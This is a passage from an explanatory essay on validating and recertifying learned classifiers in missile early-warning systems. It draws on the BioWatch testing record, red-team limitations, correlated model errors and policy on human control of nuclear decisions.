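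This objection limits what a red team's failure to find a weakness can prove, but any weakness the team does find is real, whoever thought of it. Teams also overlook attacks that their own side has already imagined. According to GAO, the TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through expedited screening lanes, but only one of the 30 scenarios that the agency's Security Operations office tested the next year used such a lane. The office had chosen its scenarios mainly by professional judgement, without consulting the formal risk assessments.

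Engineers can rely less on imagination by examining the adversary's equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes a joint office with the Defense Intelligence Agency that helps acquire foreign equipment for study and checks how closely artificial threats match real ones. In fiscal year 2025, the office supported 14 validation efforts, including one for missile-defence ground tests. Foreign hardware can reveal a feature that no American engineer would have thought of. But it shows only what an adversary has already built, and a country is unlikely to let a rival obtain its newest intercontinental missile.

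Independent teams are another remedy, and comparing their findings gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses and another finds six, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's eight, so it may have found about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 12:

*N* ≈ 8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Together the teams found ten, leaving about two undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimated total is too low if some weaknesses are hard for both teams to find, just as comparing radar and satellite records overlooks missiles that escape both. Defense Daily reported Roth as saying that the TSA's own covert airport tests had produced results very similar to his auditors' in 2015. That agreement makes a fluke unlikely, but both groups could still have overlooked the same way past security.

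Automated search can try combinations that no person would consider, but only those its simulator can represent. People are better at questioning the simulator itself, for example by asking why every simulated raid begins with all the satellites working.

### When findings expire

A red team's findings apply to the version it attacked. Suppose the team finds 12 attacks that a learned classifier misses, all because of one weakness. Developers add the 12 to the training data, and the next version detects them all. Neither the team's earlier success nor the new result shows whether the new version still has the weakness. The new result has the same limitation as a test that uses a library developers have already studied.

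Developers can preserve some of the evidence by training on six of the attacks while someone outside the team holds back the other six. If the new version misses several of the held-back attacks, the repair was too narrow. If it detects all six, the result is encouraging, but the upper limit on the miss probability for attacks of that kind is still 39 percent, even if the six are independent and representative. Inspection applies a similar rule to people, excluding a test result if the screener has been tested with the same item before. It also writes down its rules for excluding data before testing begins.

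Microsoft engineers ran into the same problem with programs that detect intruders in cloud computers. In *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection*, Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann (2017) call red-team data the best approximation to real attacks. But they warn against using data from common attack tools to adjust a model, because the model may learn to recognise the tool instead of attacks in general.

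Red teams also produce little data, since they typically break into tens of accounts, not thousands. To get more, Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend a technique that creates artificial attacks between two known ones:

*x*ₙₑw = *x* + *u*(*x*′ − *x*),

where *x* and *x*′ are the measurements from two similar attacks and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. This can produce thousands of examples, but each lies on a line between attacks that the team has already made. A classifier that detects them all has not faced a new kind of attack.

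Retraining also makes the results of unsuccessful attacks out of date, because an attack that failed against the old version might succeed against the new one. Engineers can easily replay the recorded attempts, but a replay is a weaker test than a fresh search, in which the team would adapt its later attempts to the new version's responses. At Microsoft, red-team exercises typically took place every four months, while analysts built new detection programs constantly. On that schedule, a program could enter service and be replaced before a red team attacked it.

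## What can a certificate claim, and how much should depend on the classifier?

If developers retrain a classifier every few months, officials need a certificate they can write quickly from evidence about the new version. An invented case shows what such a certificate could contain.

An early-warning radar uses a learned model to separate missiles from satellites and debris. Companies have launched thousands of satellites since the model in service, version 4, was new, and it now scores some of them close to the threshold. Developers retrain it on newer data to produce version 5, which uses the same radar, pulses and computers. Officials must decide whether version 5 may replace version 4.

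### The evidence for version 5

The red team goes first because its findings will probably lead to more retraining, which would make any earlier measurements out of date. In four weeks it finds that the classifier can label a missile surrounded by fragments as debris. Developers add some of the team's examples to the training data, and the retrained model detects the examples that someone outside the team had held back. Officials then freeze the model, and engineers start measuring.

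Engineers replay two years of radar recordings that the developers never used, and version 5 raises no false alarms. By the 3/*T* rule, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1.5 a year. The older recordings contain fewer satellites than the radar tracks now, so the engineers also run version 5 in parallel for three months to check its scores on the newest satellites.

The archive holds recordings of 400 real launches that version 4 detected. Version 5 detects them all, which puts an upper limit of about 0.75 percent on the share of such launches it would miss.

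For simulated attacks, officials set the standard before the test. Under any one threat model, version 5 may miss at most 1 percent of the attacks that version 4 detects. Engineers have 12 threat models, and for each they generate attacks until version 4 has detected 2,000. Under 11 of the models, version 5 misses three or fewer. With 95 percent confidence, its miss rate is therefore at most about 0.4 percent for each model taken alone, or about 0.6 percent for all 11 at once. Under the twelfth, a submarine-launched missile on an unusually low path, it misses 58 of the 2,000, or 2.9 percent. The average over all 12 models would have hidden this failure because it is below 1 percent.

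Finally, engineers inject 20 announced test attacks at the radar's processor, and all 20 reach the command centre.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main condition | What ends it, besides a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red team** | One known weakness is repaired | The held-back examples differ from the training ones | A new way of exploiting the weakness |
| **Replayed background** | Fewer than 1.5 false alarms a year | Today's sky resembles the recordings | Many new satellites, or new radar settings |
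| **Recorded launches** | Loses under 0.75% of such launches | The archive is a fair sample of them | A new threshold |
| **Simulated attacks** | Loses under 1% of version 4's detections, for 11 threat models | The simulator treats both versions fairly | New intelligence about a listed missile |
| **Injections** | Reports reach the command centre | The test messages match real ones | New software at either end |

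### Writing the certificate

Officials could then defend a certificate like this one:

> Version 5 may replace version 4 at this radar, at the stated threshold, for the 11 listed threat models. Under each threat model, version 5 misses less than 1 percent of the simulated attacks that version 4 detects. Version 4 will keep running and may still report submarine-launched missiles on low paths. Nobody has established the probability that either version would detect a real attack. This approval ends after 12 months, or sooner if anyone changes the classifier, the threshold or the radar's settings, or if analysts revise a listed threat model.

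The 12-month limit covers changes that nobody at the radar would notice, such as a new foreign missile. The condition about changing the model matters more for a learned model than for a rule-based program. SIPRI notes that some learned models keep adjusting their parameters after they enter service. A certificate for such a model would be out of date within days. Officials can require developers to freeze the parameters and record a digital fingerprint of the file, so anyone can check which model is running.

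Engineers couldn't defend the claim that Version 5 detects 99.9 percent of attacks, even if Version 5 had detected every simulated attack. They would have to show that coverage is above 99.9 percent and that the simulator is accurate to well within a tenth of a percentage point, and they can't show either.

Even the defensible certificate only compares version 5 with version 4. If version 4 would miss half of all real attacks, version 5 could meet every condition and miss half of them too. Small losses can also add up. If each of ten successive versions loses 0.9 percent of the attacks that its predecessor detected, the tenth will have lost almost 9 percent of the original detections, even though officials correctly approved every version. To prevent this, engineers should compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor.

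### BioWatch, a detector without a stated requirement

The United States has operated BioWatch, a system meant to detect a catastrophic release of biological weapons into the air, for more than 20 years without establishing what it can detect. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) installed the first version in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of President Bush announcing the programme in January 2003. By 2015 BioWatch had about 600 air collectors in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015).

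Each collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. Staff take the filter to a laboratory, which uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, to look for genetic signatures of five dangerous agents. If a first test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other signatures of the same agent. If these are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result". The whole process takes 12 to 36 hours.

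Nobody can release live anthrax in a city to test the system, so DHS relied on substitutes. GAO examined four key tests.

| Test | What testers used | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole system, Dugway (2013)** | Killed versions of four of the five agents, in a chamber | No smoke, dust or other urban pollutants |
| **Filter washing and DNA extraction, Dugway (2013)** | The same four killed agents | Covers only two steps |
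| **Air collection, Edgewood (2010)** | A harmless bacterium and synthetic particles | Imitates only one of the five agents |
| **PCR tests, Los Alamos (several years)** | DNA from the agents and their relatives | No airborne particles |

Some of these gaps were avoidable. The National Research Council recommended in 2004 that testers use killed strains of related organisms, which are safe enough for more realistic settings, but the Dugway test of the whole system did not use them. A separate outdoor demonstration showed that the equipment could detect a harmless imitation of one agent. But the testers had to change the PCR test to recognise the imitation, and they did not vary the concentration in a way that would let them estimate the system's sensitivity.

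DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. They had never worked out how sensitive a collector must be to detect an attack of that size, so they had nothing to compare the test results with. They relied instead on computer studies, none of which combined the best test results with the system as installed. One set modelled hypothetical detectors in ideal locations. Another used a 2004 test of an earlier system and only one agent.

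The studies for choosing collector sites also measured the "fraction of population protected", which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. If a system detects one attack that infects 100,000 people and misses nine that infect 11,000 each, this weighted figure is about 50 percent, even though the system has detected only 10 percent of the attacks that exceed the official threshold of 10,000.

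Even that threshold is uncertain, because estimates of how much anthrax it takes to infect a person come from experiments on other primates. If anthrax is more infectious than the models assume, a smaller release could cause 10,000 casualties, and the system would be less likely to detect it.

GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information about the system's ability to detect an attack, and recommended no upgrades until DHS had established what the system could detect. DHS accepted the recommendations but disputed some findings, replying that existing tests already provided a baseline for judging future improvements. GAO answered that such a baseline does not show whether the present system, or any later one, can detect the attacks it is meant for. The same objection applies to the certificate for version 5, so the certificate has to state that the detection probability is unknown.

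The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's earlier *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011) reached a similar view. It found that BioWatch's rapid deployment had left little opportunity for testing, so there was too little test data to judge properly whether the system met its users' needs.

### What the BioWatch alarms showed

From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 actionable results, and none came from an attack. Most involved the test for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. According to GAO, scientists have attributed these to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Before BioWatch, they had no reason to find out how common it was. Operating the system revealed a problem that earlier laboratory tests had missed, because those tests could not have included an organism that nobody had thought to look for.

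DHS did not count these results as false positives, because the tests had correctly found the DNA they were designed to find. The committee did, because there had been no attack. Both descriptions are accurate, but DHS's is about a step like detection in missile warning, and the committee's is about a step like discrimination. The committee's definition is more useful to a health official deciding whether to hand out antibiotics.

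In August 2011, DHS adopted a stricter limit on how many copying cycles a PCR test could take and still count as positive. In an ideal reaction, each cycle doubles the DNA, so a limit three cycles lower would require eight times as much DNA at the start. By December 2012, DHS had also introduced new tests, including some that could distinguish harmful from harmless *Francisella* species. The system then produced no actionable results through 2014.

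GAO considered the decline consistent with better discrimination but did not establish the cause. A loss of sensitivity could also have contributed, because a stricter cycle limit generally makes a PCR test less likely to detect its target. DHS had some protection against a large loss of sensitivity, since it regularly checked that laboratories could detect killed agents added to used filters. But those checks used only one concentration, so they might not have revealed a failure to detect weaker samples.

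Some local health officials told the committee that they would probably not hand out preventive drugs on the basis of a BioWatch result alone, and would wait for patients to fall ill. Waiting protects the public from a false alarm but gives up most of the early warning that the system exists to provide.

Replacing BioWatch has proved difficult. In 2012, GAO reported that the remaining tests of a faster, automated version would take an estimated three years and cost $89 million, and that limits on the use of live pathogens were among the difficulties. DHS cancelled that version in 2014. GAO's *Biodefense* describes a later project, BD21, which was to combine sensors with software that looks for anomalies. DHS paused BD21 pending an assessment of its capabilities, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

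HSToday reports that a biodefence commission considers BioWatch's accuracy "questionable" and has recommended closing it unless reliable technology can replace it. But BioWatch covered 32 metropolitan areas in 2025, and DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* describes it as the only civilian system able to give early warning of a biological attack. In September 2026, DHS opened a prize competition for AI programs that detect and identify biological threats (Camden 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). Better algorithms may well help, but their developers will need an answer to GAO's question about which attacks the system must detect, and how reliably.

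### Limiting what the classifier can do

If officials can't establish a classifier's detection probability, they can make the warning system depend less on the classifier. One way is to make the classifier advisory, so that a crew sees its output but decides for itself whether to send a report.

The danger in version 5 is that it can hide objects from the crew. If the radar model wrongly labels debris as a missile, people can check the alarm, but if it labels a missile as debris and the software removes it from the display, the crew has nothing to check. An advisory design would let the model rank objects but not delete them, which would leave more of the clutter that developers wanted the model to reduce. As a compromise, the software could remove an object only if it also matches the known orbit of a catalogued satellite.

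People also need enough time and information to disagree with the advice. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional operator who has less than two minutes to report a warning and can no longer see the raw sensor data behind it. They argue that operators tend to overestimate a system's accuracy as they get further from the data. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the US Patriot system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were supervising it. Testers could measure how well a warning crew catches errors by planting wrong labels in an isolated simulator and counting how many the crew overrules.

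Dual phenomenology also limits what any one classifier can do, but only if the two kinds of sensor produce separate judgements. Suppose a program adds an infrared score and a radar score and reports an attack when the total reaches 8. A strong glint of sunlight that scores 9 in infrared would trigger a report even if the radar score was zero. A rule requiring at least 4 from each sensor would reject it. Fusion is still useful because it can reduce noise and keep working when one sensor fails. Engineers can keep these advantages by displaying the fused result beside the separate ones and requiring the separate ones to agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed.

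In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom think China may be moving away from such separation. They cite Chinese military research on combining sensor data into a single verdict. They find little evidence that the fused results are only advisory or that each type of sensor has its own algorithm, either of which would suggest a safeguard. However, they are inferring secret procedures from published papers and acknowledge that they can't assess those procedures with high confidence.

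Another way to depend less on the classifier is to give leaders more time. Under the current US option to launch under attack, a president may have to decide before the first warhead lands. Falcone and colleagues put the flight time at about 30 minutes and the launch sequence at five, which leaves about 25 for detection, assessment and the decision. They prefer "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed strike that forces would carry out even if the president died. The president could cancel the strike if the warning proved false.

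Their proposal would reduce the harm from a false alarm or a late detection. It relies on enough weapons surviving a first strike, and they cite simulations suggesting that hundreds of missiles in silos would. It also relies on the cancellation getting through. They acknowledge that an adversary might make several systems show a convincing fake attack and then cut communications. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review took the opposite position, that the ability to launch promptly preserves options and deters a surprise attack.

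### Why two models may fail together

An independent second path to a warning would help if it detected the attacks that version 5 misses. Developers could train another model with a different design and let either model report an attack. If each misses 5 percent of simulated attacks and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 0.25 percent.

Now suppose that both developers trained on attacks from the same simulator, which lacks a certain decoy. If 10 percent of possible real attacks use the decoy and both models miss all of those, the chance that both miss is

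0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 10.2%.

This is about 41 times the figure from the simulated tests. More tests with the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because none of its attacks use the decoy. In those tests, the two models' errors are independent.

The general formula makes the shared part explicit. Let *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₂(*x*) be the chances that the two models miss an attack of kind *x*, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their averages over all possible attacks. If the models' remaining errors are independent for each kind of attack, then

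P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + Cov(*m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*)).

The covariance is positive when the same attacks tend to be hard for both models. In the example, each model misses 14.5 percent of real attacks. Multiplying the two averages gives 2.1 percent, and the covariance adds the other 8.1 points.

A rule based on orbital mechanics would be better to pair with version 5. Software can trace an object's path backwards and forwards to check whether it meets the ground at both ends, like a ballistic missile's, or goes round the Earth, like a satellite's. Engineers can derive this rule from gravity without any simulated attacks, so a decoy missing from the simulator would not affect it. The rule would fail for gliders and other weapons that manoeuvre, but a learned model might still recognise some of those.

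The two paths can easily lose their independence. Engineers might tune the rule's tolerances on the same simulated attacks, or give the rule only the objects that version 5 has approved. Both paths also need the radar to detect the object. Engineers can look for some shared weaknesses by making the simulated radar echoes steadily fainter. If both paths stop working at the same echo strength, the second adds little protection against missiles with faint echoes.

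Letting either path report an attack on its own will usually increase false alarms. Officials may therefore be tempted to require both paths to agree, which would make misses more likely. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes the same problem in the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome".

### Should learned models stay out of warning?

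The case for keeping classifiers out of warning systems until someone has validated them is strongest when a model would replace an existing warning path. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Messmer adds that very little data exist from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises may misread the signals in a nuclear one. SIPRI also lists unreliable output and vulnerability to cyberattack among the obstacles to adoption.

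But whether a learned model can meet the condition depends on what "validated" means. If it means measuring the detection probability for a real nuclear attack, the condition can never be met in peacetime, and the policy is a permanent ban. If it means passing the tests for a narrow certificate, some learned models could meet it.

The existing system would also fail the strict version, because nobody has tested its rules or crews on a nuclear attack. According to War on the Rocks, planners script nuclear exercises months in advance, with political tension that builds in a familiar way, and many people on watch do not believe that a surprise attack could happen. In 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, and headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly.

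Human judgement has also prevented disaster. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. Messmer recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with so few and treated the report as false. He was right, but the same reasoning could fail in a real attack if a faulty classifier labelled 195 of 200 missiles as debris and showed the officer only five.

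People, rules and learned models aren't equally uncertain, even though none of them has been tested on a real attack. An engineer can read a rule and work out what it will do with a missile that nobody has built yet, and an officer can notice that a report makes no political sense. A learned model may handle complicated data better than either, but engineers have fewer ways to predict how it will respond to something new. This seems a good reason to demand more evidence before giving a learned model authority, but not to exclude it from every task.

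Supporters have a reasonable case for limited uses. Messmer thinks AI could find patterns faster than people can and so give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Richter and Tom report similar hopes among several Chinese analysts, who believe AI could improve the data and help distinguish real alarms from false ones. Engineers can check whether a new model raises fewer false alarms by running it beside the old one, but fewer false alarms should count in its favour only if tests show that it detects recorded launches and simulated attacks at least as well as the old one.

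Priorities may differ between countries. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike US military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. A country with a small arsenal may fear losing it to an undetected attack. Its officials might accept a lower threshold, and more false alarms, than American officials would.

### Laws, test rules and the United Nations

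Governments have made more rules about who may decide to use nuclear weapons than about how well a warning classifier must work. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decision. Neither text prevents a learned model from supplying the warning the president acts on.

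The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. That seems to cover warning, but a later administration can change the policy, and a human who sees only the classifier's output could arguably satisfy it.

The Pentagon's test rules come closer to addressing recertification. In 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on accrediting simulations and, that December, another on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon system operates. A warning classifier is not a weapon, so the directive probably doesn't cover it, but officials could apply the same requirement. None of these documents sets a minimum detection probability for missile warning.

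In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for continued human control and oversight of such systems. The resolution does not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against it.
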